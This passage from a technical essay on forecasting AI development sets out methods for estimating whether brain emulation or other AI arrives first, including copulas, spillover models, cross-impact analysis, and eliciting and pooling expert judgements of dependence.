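Errors common to many forecasts can also link technologies. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, reports a study which found that current methods overestimated the costs of energy technologies. If forecasters are too pessimistic about technology in general, both routes to AI will tend to arrive earlier than expected. This can happen without any physical cause connecting the routes, so a structural model built only from physical drivers would miss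 it.

### Structural models or copulas

Until news arrives, a Gaussian copula can do everything the small joint model does. The joint model requires guesses for four loadings, but these affect which route arrives first only through the correlation they imply, 0.11, and a copula requires only that correlation. The extra guesses are worth making if the forecaster wants to update on a driver or estimate the effect of a policy, or finds it easier to judge how chip prices affect each route than to pick a correlation directly.

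A structural model is also easier to criticise than a bare correlation. Hanson could object to one step in Sandberg's model, and Sandberg could replace that step and report the result, whereas a critic can say little about a correlation of 0.27 except that it seems high or low. This advantage shrinks as models gain parameters. METR found the 33-parameter model very complex, and reports that a single parameter, which few people could estimate with confidence, could move the model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

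Neither method has passed the kind of test that Farmer and Lafond applied to costs. METR thinks its own model probably can't be tested this way, because AI did too little AI research before 2025. Sandberg says his results are largely a combination of his own guesses. A simulation's many steps can make such guesses look more like evidence than a bare correlation does.

The most serious weakness of a structural model is that it leaves out the effects of any driver its builder forgot, whereas a correlation chosen for a copula can allow for unknown causes. The remedy, also used in nuclear safety, is to model the known drivers and then allow some correlation between the parts they leave unexplained. In the running example with the first driver, a correlation of 0.2 between $e_A$ and $e_B$ lowers B's chance of coming first from 3.9% to 2.5%, while −0.2 raises it to 5.3%. These modest correlations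 change the answer about as much as learning the state of the computing industry would.

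## Progress on one route that helps or hinders the other

A shared cause such as cheaper computing can bring both routes forward without either affecting the other. But progress on one route can also affect the other directly. For example, AI software traces neurons for brain researchers, and a discovery about the brain could give AI engineers a better learning method. Both kinds of link make the arrival dates dependent, but policy can affect them differently. If governments halted AI research while chips kept improving, brain emulation researchers would still get cheaper chips but would not get better tracing software.

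### After the first arrival

An effect that begins only after the first route has arrived cannot change which route was first. Suppose AI arrives first. It might then take over brain research and finish an emulation within two years, or nobody might ever use it to study the brain, but AI was first in both cases. The same reasoning applies to every possible history, so later help does not change emulation's chance of coming first. The competing-risks formula gives the same result because it uses only the hazards from before either route has arrived.

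Later help can still change the gap between the arrivals enormously. In the earlier example, de novo AI has a hazard of 8% a year, and emulation has a hazard of 0.4% until AI arrives. The table varies emulation's hazard after that, assuming that an early emulation would not affect AI:

| Emulation's yearly hazard after AI arrives | Chance that emulation is first | Median further wait for emulation if AI is first | Correlation between the two dates |
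|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (no help) | 4.8% | 173 years | 0 |
| 2% | 4.8% | 35 years | 0.18 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 3.5 years | 0.86 |

A strong correlation between the two routes' arrival dates doesn't show that the routes affected each other before the first arrival, and only effects before then can change which route arrives first.

If emulation comes first, it could also shorten the wait for the next route, but this would not change which route arrived first. Eth suggests that emulated researchers, who might think much faster than biological ones, could help build de novo AI, and that a working emulation might make neuromorphic AI easier to build because the two are similar.

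Expectations about one route can affect the other before either arrives. If funders believe that AI will eventually do most of the work on emulation, they may not pay for microscopes now. That makes emulation less likely to arrive first, even if the belief turns out to be wrong. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition gives funders a reason to wait. It estimates that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save only about a week of the time needed to build an emulation afterwards, largely because AI would redo most of the intellectual work.

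### Nested requirements

Sometimes a list of requirements is enough to rule out one order. The requirements of routes A and B are nested if B needs everything that A needs, and perhaps more. Let $R_A$ and $R_B$ be the two lists, and $t_i$ the date on which requirement $i$ is ready. If each route arrives as soon as it has everything on its list, then

$$T_A=\max_{i\in R_A}t_i\ \le\ \max_{i\in R_B}t_i=T_B .$$

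The inequality holds because adding items to a list cannot make its latest date earlier. A therefore cannot arrive after B, though both may arrive at the same time.

Multiplying separate forecasts for the two routes would miss the dependence between them. Suppose route A needs only cheap enough chips, which have a 60% chance of being ready in 2035 and are otherwise ready in 2055. Route B needs the same chips and a set of brain data, which is equally likely to be ready in 2035 or 2060. B then has a 30% chance of arriving in 2035, and A has a 40% chance of not arriving until 2055. A forecaster who assumed independence would multiply these and give B a 12% chance of coming first. The true chance is zero, because B cannot arrive without the chips and A arrives as soon as they are ready.

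Nesting also provides a check on the forecasts. If the forecasts give B a higher probability than A of arriving by some date, then either a forecast is wrong or the requirements are not nested.

De novo AI and emulation are not nested, since de novo AI needs no brain scans and emulation doesn't require a breakthrough in training methods. Neuromorphic AI and emulation come closer to being nested, but on Eth's map neuromorphic AI depends mainly on knowing the brain's general principles, while emulation depends mainly on knowing its details. If someone collected the details without learning the principles, emulation could arrive before neuromorphic AI.

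Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers could emulate a brain without understanding how it works, as the opening section described. But in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that anyone trying to build an emulation would come to understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough to build other brain-like AI. Measuring and simulating everything that a wiring map leaves out, such as gene expression and the chemical signals that spread outside synapses, would be hopeless, so researchers must work out which parts are essential. Byrnes thinks they cannot do that without understanding the brain.

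Byrnes's later post *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* tentatively associates a rival view with Robin Hanson and the researcher Davidad. A reply to *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, evidently also by Byrnes, compares the problem to copying a computer chip. The fastest modern computer cannot run the 1972 game Pong in real time by simulating every transistor in the chip. This shows that copying can take a prohibitive amount of computation when nobody knows what to leave out, but not that neurons are too fine a level to copy. A very slow emulation would also still count as an arrival if the criterion ignored speed.

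If Byrnes is right, the knowledge needed for neuromorphic AI is part of the knowledge needed for emulation. Emulation could then come first only if the people who knew how to build neuromorphic AI kept that knowledge secret or chose not to use it, or if they finished the emulation before anyone could build neuromorphic AI.

### Bostrom's argument about spillover

Bostrom expected spillover even without strict nesting. In The Conversation, he predicted that work on emulation would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a crude emulation with a distorted, human-like mind, and that a faithful copy of a person would come later still. He calls such a link technology coupling. *Superintelligence 27* summarises it as the risk that people who try to build an emulation get neuromorphic AI instead.

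The argument needs four premises, of which Bostrom leaves the last two implicit:

1. Emulation research yields useful knowledge about the brain before it yields an emulation.
2. Neuromorphic AI needs only some of that knowledge.
3. Other people can obtain the knowledge and want to use it.
4. They can turn it into human-level AI before the emulation project finishes.

A made-up race among three routes shows how much this could matter. De novo AI has a hazard of 8% a year and neuromorphic AI 1%. Emulation must pass two stages, each with a hazard of 5% a year: accurate models of parts of the brain, then a complete emulation. Spillover means that finishing the first stage raises the hazard of neuromorphic AI from 1% to 10%. Emulation comes first only if both of its stages finish before either rival arrives, which has probability

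$$\frac{5}{5+1+8}\times\frac{5}{5+10+8}=7.8\% .$$

The table compares this with three variations:

| | Emulation first | Neuromorphic AI first | De novo AI first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spillover | 12.8% | 9.7% | 77.6% |
| Spillover | 7.8% | 22.7% | 69.6% |
| Spillover, first stage twice as fast | 11.4% | 28.1% | 60.4% |
| Spillover, second stage twice as fast | 12.8% | 19.9% | 67.3% |

Speeding up the first stage helps neuromorphic AI more than emulation, which is Bostrom's worry. Speeding up the second stage helps emulation and hurts neuromorphic AI, because it leaves rivals less time to use the partial results. A funder who wants emulation to arrive first would therefore do better to support work that only a complete emulation needs. Eth accepts Bostrom's argument as a general rule but thinks the effect of each technology needs separate study.

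### Partial brain emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* expands on the first premise. It defines a partial brain emulation as anything that reproduces some of the features that make human brains powerful. A partial emulation need not speak or think, and could be an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The term also covers the methods for making them.

The essay argues that a project to emulate a brain must pass through many stages of partial understanding before the emulation is complete. A brain has many kinds of cells, circuits and chemical processes, and some are far easier to study than others, so researchers will understand some parts years before they understand the rest. A project could avoid this only if it obtained almost no usable data until the end and then obtained everything at once. That could happen if most of the work went into building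 a scanner, but the essay considers it very unlikely.

Using machine learning to fill the gaps would make the problem worse. Training a replacement part that works is easier than training one that works the same way as the human original. A project that did this could end up with a capable system that is only partly human, and would have shown AI developers how to build one.

The project could instead settle for the short-lived emulation described in the opening section, which cannot learn. According to the essay, this would avoid revealing how brains learn, but the emulation would lose most of its usefulness. The argument therefore depends on what counts as the arrival of emulation. A project might simulate a human brain for a few seconds without discovering any learning rules, but a lasting emulation has to reproduce the learning processes that AI developers would most like to copy.

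### Would the knowledge really spread?

A wiring map may reveal little about how the brain learns. Byrnes compares the connections in the cortex to the parameters of a trained AI model. Both record the result of learning but give only indirect evidence about the method. According to another reply in the same exchange, mapping a whole brain is unlikely to show anything about a typical small piece of cortex that cheaper studies have not already shown.

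Much of the argument still holds despite this objection, because a wiring map is not an emulation. The reply agrees with the essay that a project aiming at a true human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge along the way, but it suggests an order of work that would reduce the danger. If researchers had a complete human wiring map before they discovered the learning rules, they might need only a short time to finish the emulation. With the 10% hazard from the three-route example, neuromorphic AI has a 10% chance of arriving in a one-year window and a 63% chance of arriving in a ten-year one.

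Byrnes thinks that if complete maps of human brains already exist, AI and emulation could arrive at nearly the same time, but also lists reasons emulation might take years longer. Engineers might replace the parts of the brain they did not understand with artificial ones, which would be good enough for AI but not for an emulation. Or the best way to run the brain's algorithms on a chip might store memories in a different form, making a particular person's memories hard to transfer. The maps may also not be finished before AI arrives. In 2023 Byrnes thought it "not crazy to hope for" whole human maps in the 2030s, and a commenter who works on brain mapping replied that even a whole mouse map within about a decade was somewhat optimistic.

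AI developers may also have little use for partial results. A slide presentation from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argues that AI has largely separated from neuroscience because engineering intelligence mostly needs more data and computing power. The 2026 memo reaches a similar conclusion from the history of major deep-learning innovations. It puts neuroscience's contribution at about 20% over the whole history, on a generous count, 5% over the past 15 years, and almost nothing over the past five. By its estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before human-level AI exists would make that AI arrive about a day sooner.

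A shift of one day would almost never change which route comes first, but an average of one day could include a small chance of a much larger effect. The memo also considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience produces a discovery worth five years of AI progress, though it regards this as generous. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that neuroscience has contributed little to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscientists have understood so far. On that view, the past is a poor guide to what would happen when an emulation was nearly finished. The two positions are compatible, because early work on emulation could have almost no effect on AI while the last stages had a large one.

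Secrecy could in principle stop the spread. Byrnes allows that emulation could come first if a giant project had perfect secrecy and unlimited time, but he doubts that such a project could avoid leaks and argues that even knowing that something is possible helps others. The project's scale would make secrecy harder, since scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,500 to 4,000 workers, according to the memo. But the scanning staff would not need to know the learning rules. A small team could hold those, and would need to keep them secret only until the emulation worked. If the chance of a leak were 10% a year, a secret would have a 90% chance of lasting one year and a 35% chance of lasting ten.

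Another reply proposes emulating flies and mice first, so that researchers could learn which details matter long before they emulated a human. This would make an emulation easier to test, but it might not reduce spillover, because a learning rule found in a mouse could be as useful to AI developers as one found in a human.

Spillover would also matter less if neuromorphic AI were already well advanced. If Flourish or another company had discovered the brain's main algorithms on its own, emulation research would reveal little that was new. The essay accepts that racing to finish an emulation might then be worth trying.

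### What AI does for emulation

AI also helps emulation, mainly by speeding up the proofreading described earlier. In a one-cubic-millimetre sample of human cortex, experts spent over three and a half hours proofreading each neuron. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, according to the memo. Better AI could eliminate almost all of that work, and the computing needed to trace the neurons automatically might cost only $0.5 million to $5 million.

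According to the memo, preparing each cubic millimetre of brain tissue takes four to five days, mostly spent waiting for gels to set and chemicals to soak in, and a human brain contains about 1.2 million such blocks. More equipment lets workers process more blocks at once, but each block still takes as long. Research on learning rules has a similar limit, because lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Simulating molecules could replace some experiments, but each simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. AI might reduce that cost by finding better algorithms.

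The memo estimates how long the remaining steps would take if human-level AI arrived tomorrow:

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Find out how neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

Each step depends on the one before it. The memo estimates a total of roughly six months if everything works the first time and somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment, but it considers more than a year more realistic. A cautious project might also test on monkeys first. These are estimates of how fast emulation could follow, not forecasts that it will. They assume that somebody wants an emulation enough to pay for it. Doubt about that assumption may be why the Metaculus forecasters mentioned earlier gave emulation only a 1% chance of arriving within five years of AGI.

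These effects all concern the gap after AI arrives. Which route arrives first depends on how much weaker AI speeds up emulation before then, and the slow steps limit that help. If emulation needed another 25 years, five for tracing and analysis and 20 for laboratory work, making the tracing and analysis instantaneous would still leave 20 years. The same progress would probably bring de novo AI forward by more than five years.

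### Cross-impact analysis

Cross-impact analysis is a method for combining many such effects in one forecast. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first turned it into a card game, in which players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether each future event happened. Gordon and Hayward wrote a computer version in 1968. The usual procedure, which Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, sets out, has four steps:

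1. Experts list the events and give each an initial probability of happening by some date.
2. They fill in a matrix of influences by answering, for every pair, "If this event happens, what is the new probability of that one?"
3. A program picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the others. It repeats this until it has decided every event.
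4. It runs the whole process many times and counts how often each event happens.

In an example with invented probabilities, a working partial emulation of the human cortex has a 40% chance by 2040, and neuromorphic AI has a 20% chance. An expert expects the chance of neuromorphic AI to rise to 35% if the partial emulation succeeds. The chance of neuromorphic AI if the emulation fails must then be 10% for the overall chance to remain 20%, because $0.4\times0.35+0.6\times0.10=0.20$.

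The program stores these influences as odds ratios. The odds of neuromorphic AI start at $0.20/0.80=0.25$ and rise to $0.35/0.65=0.54$ if the partial emulation happens, so the program multiplies the odds by about 2.15 in that case. If there were more events, it would multiply the odds by one ratio for each event already decided. Using odds keeps every probability between 0 and 100%.

An expert's probability estimates can easily contradict each other. In Gordon's example, one event has a 50% chance and another has a 60% chance. Out of 100 possible futures, both events must happen in at least 10 and at most 50. If the second event happens, the chance of the first must therefore be between 10/60 and 50/60, or about 17% and 83%. An expert who gives an answer outside this range has to change one of the three numbers.

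The expert's answers must also be consistent with each other. Suppose the expert in the 2040 example also says that the partial emulation would have a 50% chance if neuromorphic AI happened. That answer is within the permitted range, but it implies that both events happen in 10% of futures ($0.2\times0.5$), while the earlier 35% implies that both happen in 14% ($0.4\times0.35$). The program decides the partial emulation first in half of its runs and neuromorphic AI first in the other half, so it reports that both happen in 12%. It still returns the initial 40% and 20%, so checking those totals would not reveal the contradiction.

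Gordon's own four-event illustration has the same problem. Event 1 has a 25% chance, rising to 60% if event 2 happens, and event 2 has a 40% chance, rising to 50% if event 1 happens. If these are read as ordinary conditional probabilities, the chance of both events is 24% when calculated from event 2's probability and 12.5% when calculated from event 1's.

The expert may have been thinking about causes instead. One can consistently believe that partial emulations would help neuromorphic AI a great deal and that neuromorphic AI would do little for partial emulations. But the success of neuromorphic AI would also be evidence that a partial emulation had helped it, so the probability of partial emulations given neuromorphic AI could be higher than the causal effect alone suggests. As with the earlier question about a ban on AI, an interviewer has to make clear whether the question is about a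 causal effect or a conditional probability.

Newer probabilistic versions fit a single joint distribution to all the answers. In the 2040 example, only the chance that both events happen is left to choose. Choosing it to minimise the squared errors in the two conditional answers gives 10.8%, which changes the expert's 35% to 27% and 50% to 54%. A Bayesian network, which gives each event a probability for every combination of its direct causes, avoids the conflict because the expert gives conditional probabilities in only one direction. Three numbers would be enough here: 40% for the partial emulation, 35% for neuromorphic AI if the partial emulation happens, and 10% if it doesn't.

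None of these versions gives an ordering probability if it records only whether events happen by 2040, because neuromorphic AI and a complete emulation could both happen by then in either order. A forecaster can solve this by running the program year by year and updating the hazards whenever an event happens, as in the three-route example above. But the number of conditional judgements grows quickly with the number of events. Gordon counts 90 for ten events and 1,560 for 40, before allowing for effects that depend on three or more events together.

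## Asking experts about dependence and pooling their answers

Cross-impact analysis needs a conditional probability for every pair of events. A forecaster who already has date distributions for two routes needs only one more number to set the correlation in a Gaussian copula. It is hard to find a question about dependence that experts can answer well. With several experts, the forecaster must also combine their answers without changing what they imply about which route arrives first.

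### Four questions

In the running example, route A has a median wait of 8 years and route B one of 40. An interviewer could ask an expert any of these questions:

- What is the rank correlation between the two dates?
- If A came ten years late, when would B come?
- What is the chance that both routes arrive before their median dates, or both after?
- What is the chance that B arrives first?

If the expert's view fits a Gaussian copula, each answer implies the others:

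| Correlation in the copula | Rank correlation | B's median wait if A takes 18 years | Chance that both fall on the same side of their medians | Chance that B is first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.48 | 28 years | 33% | 10.8% |
| 0 | 0 | 40 years | 50% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 57 years | 67% | 1.7% |
| 0.8 | 0.79 | 71 years | 80% | 0.04% |

The rank correlation here is Spearman's version, which is the ordinary correlation between the two dates' quantiles.

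For the conditional median, let $m$ be the expert's new median wait for B. The log-standard deviations are 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, so the implied correlation is

$$\rho=\frac{0.8\,\ln(m/40)}{0.7\,\ln(18/8)} .$$

If an expert thinks that B would also be ten years late, they answer 50 years, which implies a correlation of 0.31. The question should be about learning that A is late, not about a ban that delays it.

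Experts can be asked for the chance $q$ that both dates fall on the same side of their medians, which gives $\rho=\sin\left[\pi\left(q-\tfrac12\right)\right]$. Answers of 60%, 67% and 75%, which may feel similar, give B a 3.5%, 1.7% and 0.3% chance of arriving first. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, argues that this question deserves more use. The question doesn't work for a route with less than a 50% chance of ever arriving, because that route has no finite median date.

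Asking experts directly which route will arrive first avoids the need for a copula. It also avoids a problem with the other three questions, whose answers are affected by any help the first route to arrive gives the other. An expert who expects AI to finish an emulation soon after AI arrives should report a high correlation between the actual dates, even though such help cannot change the order. A forecaster who put that correlation into a Gaussian copula would be treating the later help as a shared cause.

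A forecaster can't tell from an ordering probability alone when B is likely to win, so it is worth asking each expert for at least one of the other quantities too. If an expert's answers are inconsistent, either the expert has misunderstood a question or the Gaussian copula doesn't fit.

### How well people answer

*Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) explains how to turn several kinds of expert answer into a copula. In one example, an expert is told that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and estimates that his weight is at the 60th. The estimated weight is 10 percentile points above the median and the height is 20, so the rank correlation $r$ is 10/20, or 0.5. The corresponding Gaussian copula has $\rho=2\sin(\pi r/6)$, which is about 0.52.

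Another of Clemen and Reilly's questions is how likely it is that the lighter of two randomly chosen men is also the shorter. The answer gives Kendall's tau, and therefore the copula's correlation. They warn that this method may be less useful for one-time events. To answer the equivalent question about AI, an expert would have to imagine two separate histories of the century.

They tested both methods, along with a direct question about the correlation, on 58 business students. Each student judged how closely the monthly returns moved together within three pairs of investments, whose true correlations were 0.95, 0.74 and 0.17. When asked directly, the students gave average answers of 0.81, 0.62 and 0.25, so as a group they ranked the pairs correctly but underestimated the two strong correlations. The average error was about 0.25 for all three methods.

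How much an error of that size matters depends on the quantity being forecast. Clemen and Reilly's example is a fictional airline deciding whether to buy an aircraft. When they shifted its correlations by 0.25 in various combinations, the expected profit stayed within 7% of the original in half of the cases. An ordering probability can be much more sensitive. If the true rank correlation in the running example is 0.48, an error of 0.25 in one direction gives B a 4.1% chance of coming first, and the same error in the other direction gives it 0.15%. In the close race, with medians of 12 and 15 years, the same errors give 41% and 34%.

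*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six methods in two experiments. According to Werner and colleagues, the participants were MBA students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or a stock and an index. Asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate and least variable answers, and participants found it the easiest method. A seven-point verbal scale, from a very strong negative relationship to a very strong positive one, also did well. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. This result counts against the question about both sides of the medians, which also asks for a joint probability, though an unusually simple one.

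Other experiments give less support to the direct question. Werner and colleagues cite researchers who found it unreliable even with trained statisticians. In a 2010 experiment by Revie and others, the most accurate method was to ask how the expected value of one quantity would change if the other turned out higher, which is close to asking for a conditional median.

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 people with statistical training how emissions from power stations were related to air pollution in Alabama. The participants studied one data set based on real measurements and another with altered correlations. For each, half of them gave a correlation and then ratios of correlations, while the other half gave conditional probabilities. Participants who gave correlations and ratios had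 an average error of 0.23 on the realistic data, compared with 0.43 to 0.49 for the other three combinations of method and data set. Their method therefore worked better only where the relationships made physical sense. Participants who were good at judging uncertain quantities were not necessarily good at judging dependence, so a forecaster cannot assume that the people with the best record of forecasting dates are the right ones to ask about dependence.

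Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles (2018), in *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts*, list common mistakes in judging dependence. One is to confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. Suppose the chance of arriving by 2050 is 80% for AI, 10% for emulation and 9% for both. The chance of emulation given AI is then 11%, but the chance of AI given emulation is 90%. Another mistake is to expect two quantities to match too closely. If one is at its 90th percentile and their rank correlation is 0.5, the other should on average be at its 70th percentile, but many people would say the 90th. People also overestimate a conditional probability when they can picture one event causing the other. It may help to ask experts for their reasons, and for alternative scenarios, before asking for any numbers.

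These experiments are weak evidence about AI because the students had seen many people of different heights and weights, while nobody has seen several races between emulation and other AI. The results are a better guide to which questions confuse people than to how accurate an expert on emulation would be.

### Pool the order, not the dates

Suppose one expert is sure that A will arrive in 2032 and B in 2042. Another is sure that A will arrive in 2060 and B in 2070. They disagree about the pace of progress, but both are certain that A will arrive first.

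A forecaster who averages the two experts' date forecasts gives A a 50% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 50% chance of 2060, and gives B a 50% chance of arriving in 2042 and a 50% chance of 2070. If the forecaster then assumes that the two dates are independent, B has a 25% chance of coming first, which is the chance that A arrives in 2060 and B in 2042. Neither expert thinks that this pair of dates is possible.

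The usual way to combine probabilities is a linear pool, which is a weighted average. If expert $i$ has weight $w_i$ and joint distribution $P_i$, the pooled probability of any event is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities for it. "B arrives first" is an event, so

$$P(T_B<T_A)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(T_B<T_A).$$

It makes no difference whether the forecaster pools the joint distributions and then works out the order, or works out each expert's order and pools the results. But averaging the date forecasts first, and then assuming independence, gives

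$$\sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,P\left(T_B^{(i)}<T_A^{(j)}\right),$$

where $T_B^{(i)}$ is B's date according to expert $i$ and $T_A^{(j)}$ is A's date according to expert $j$. Whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, the formula compares one expert's date for B with another expert's date for A. The rule is therefore to keep each expert's joint view, compute the ordering probability from it, and only then pool.

The error can be large even when the experts are uncertain. Suppose one expert gives median waits of 4 years for A and 20 for B, and another gives 16 and 80. Both use the log-standard deviations of the running example and treat the two dates as independent. Each then gives B a 6.5% chance of coming first, so the pooled chance is also 6.5%. Averaging their date forecasts first and then calculating the chance gives 14%.

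In this example, the logarithms of the two waiting times have a correlation of 0.46 in the pooled distribution, although each expert put it at zero. If the pessimist is right, both routes are late, so not knowing which expert to believe makes the dates dependent. Some theorists want a pool to preserve independence whenever every expert agrees on it. Werner and colleagues question that requirement unless there is also a structural reason for independence, and in this example the requirement would produce the wrong order.

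Many surveys collect only dates, but a forecaster can still work out the limits that each expert's dates place on the order, then average those limits. For the two certain experts, this gives B no chance of being first, whereas the limits from their averaged forecasts allow a chance of up to 50%. Averaging the limits never gives a wider range than averaging the forecasts first, because the largest value of an average cannot exceed the average of the largest values.

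### When the pooling rule fails

The rule depends on linear pooling. Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, also describes logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' probabilities, each raised to a power, and rescales the result to total 100%. With this method, the order of operations matters again:

| | B first, before 2050 | B first, after 2050 | A first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 40% | 10% | 50% |
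| Second expert | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Logarithmic pool | 22% | 22% | 56% |

Both experts give B a 50% chance of coming first, but the pooled probability is 44% because they disagree about when B would win. The joint distributions of the two experts who are certain of different dates can't be pooled logarithmically, because each expert gives zero probability to the other's dates.

Simple averaging also fails for conditional forecasts. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance that neither route has arrived by 2045, and a 40% chance that B comes first if so. Another gives 90% and 10%. Averaging the conditional answers gives 25%, but if neither route has arrived by 2045, the second expert should count for more, having thought that outcome much more likely. The correct pooled answer is $(0.1\times0.4+0.9\times0.1)/(0.1+0.9)$, or 13%. Anyone pooling yearly hazards has to reweight the experts this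 way every year.

Averaging can also waste information. Suppose two experts both started at 50%, then each found separate evidence that lowered B's chance to 20%. Someone who had all the evidence would multiply the odds and reach about 6%, but the average is 20%. If both experts had instead read the same report, 20% would be right. Save used 47 real studies to test a method that models the dependence between experts, and found it added little. Correcting the experts' systematic biases, such as overconfidence, helped more. That correction needs test questions with known answers, which are hard to find for emulation.

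There is better evidence that asking more people helps. Winkler and Clemen found in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004) that averaging correlation judgements made them more accurate, and that adding experts generally helped much more than having the same expert use additional methods. Werner and colleagues found 53 published case studies in which experts judged dependence, but in over a third of them the researchers did not report how they combined the answers.

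### Answers that contradict each other

The interviewer can catch some mistakes by checking that an expert's ordering probability lies within the bounds set by the same expert's two date forecasts. The forecasts in the running example allow B at most a 28% chance of coming first, so an expert who gives those forecasts and also gives B a 35% chance has contradicted themselves. The interviewer should show the expert the conflict and let them choose which answer to change. The chances that A is first, that B is first, that they tie and that neither arrives must also add up to 100%. With three routes, the correlations constrain each other. If AI and neuromorphic AI have a correlation of 0.8, and so do neuromorphic AI and emulation, then AI and emulation must have a correlation of at least 0.28.

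The test works on individuals but can fail for group medians:

| | A arrives | B arrives | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 2032 | 2030 | B |
| Second expert | 2050 | 2045 | B |
| Third expert | 2032 | 2045 | A |
| Median date or majority view | 2032 | 2045 | B |

Each expert's answers are consistent, but the median dates put A 13 years ahead of B even though two of the three experts expect B first. This matters because surveys and forecasting sites often report medians. If every expert's probabilities pass the test, their average does too.

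A survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published by the research group AI Impacts in 2024, produced the best-known contradiction in AI forecasting. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both concern feasibility, not adoption. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, or only slightly later. But the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

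The wording may explain much of the gap. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, and the question about labour followed several others about particular jobs. The researchers answered in 2023, so the dates are now old, but the 69-year gap shows that it is unsafe to compare forecasts from separately worded questions. Metaculus's median date for emulation, 2073, falls between the two. A forecaster would conclude that AI is ahead if they compared 2073 with the date for machine intelligence, but that emulation is ahead by more than 40 years if they used the date for labour.

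Questions with narrower criteria are clearer, but they are further from what most people mean by human-level AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, as measured by METR. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

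The format for stating a probability can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage. When they gave odds of one in some number, after seeing the odds of other events, the median was about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. An ordering probability of 1% could be just as sensitive, so it would be better to ask for it in both formats.

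### Scoring a forecast that may take decades

A good scoring rule rewards honesty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$.

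A score that rewards honest forecasts can still be weak evidence of who forecasts better when it comes from only one race. Suppose one forecaster gives emulation a 1% chance of coming first and another gives it 5%. If AI comes first, the first forecaster gets the better score, but the two had given that result 99% and 95%, a ratio of only 1.04. That difference is too small to justify trusting one much more than the other.

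The first arrival settles the order, and it can happen long before both dates are known. In the running example, there is an even chance of a first arrival within about eight years if the dates are independent, while B has an even chance of taking more than 40 years.

Forecasters who give yearly hazards can get a score every year before then. One possible score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened that year, whether A, B or neither. The yearly scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole history. If one forecaster gives a first arrival an 8.4% chance each year and another gives it 4%, ten years without an arrival are 1.6 times as likely under the second forecast. But this mostly tests how soon they expect the first arrival, not which route they expect to arrive first.

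Earlier milestones provide more data. The institute also asked in its 2026 survey how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median answers were between three and four hours. To test judgements of dependence, a forecaster would need pairs of such questions, for example on the price of AI chips and the cost of mapping a neuron in 2028. Over many pairs, experts who understand the dependence should give higher probabilities to the combinations that occur than they would by multiplying their separate forecasts. A good record on milestones wouldn't prove that they understand the final step to human-level AI or a working emulation.

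When data reveal the true correlation, the forecaster can score an expert's estimate directly. Werner and colleagues describe a score that equals 1 for a perfect match and falls as the expert's joint distribution moves away from the true one. For two quantities with a Gaussian copula, it is

$$D=1-\sqrt{1-\frac{\left[(1-\rho^2)(1-\hat\rho^2)\right]^{1/4}}{\left[1-\left(\frac{\rho+\hat\rho}{2}\right)^2\right]^{1/2}}},$$

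where $\rho$ is the true correlation and $\hat\rho$ the expert's. An expert who says 0.2 when the truth is 0.5 scores 0.87, while one who says 0.5 when the truth is 0.8 scores 0.77. The same error costs more when the dependence is strong, which suits ordering probabilities, since in the lopsided race they also change proportionally more at high correlations.

Another approach is to ask experts what a panel will say later. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked its members what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios in 2030 as the closest match to the state of AI. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later reworded its report to clarify that this was a predicted share of panellists, not a 23% probability of rapid progress. An expert could be certain that progress will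 not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

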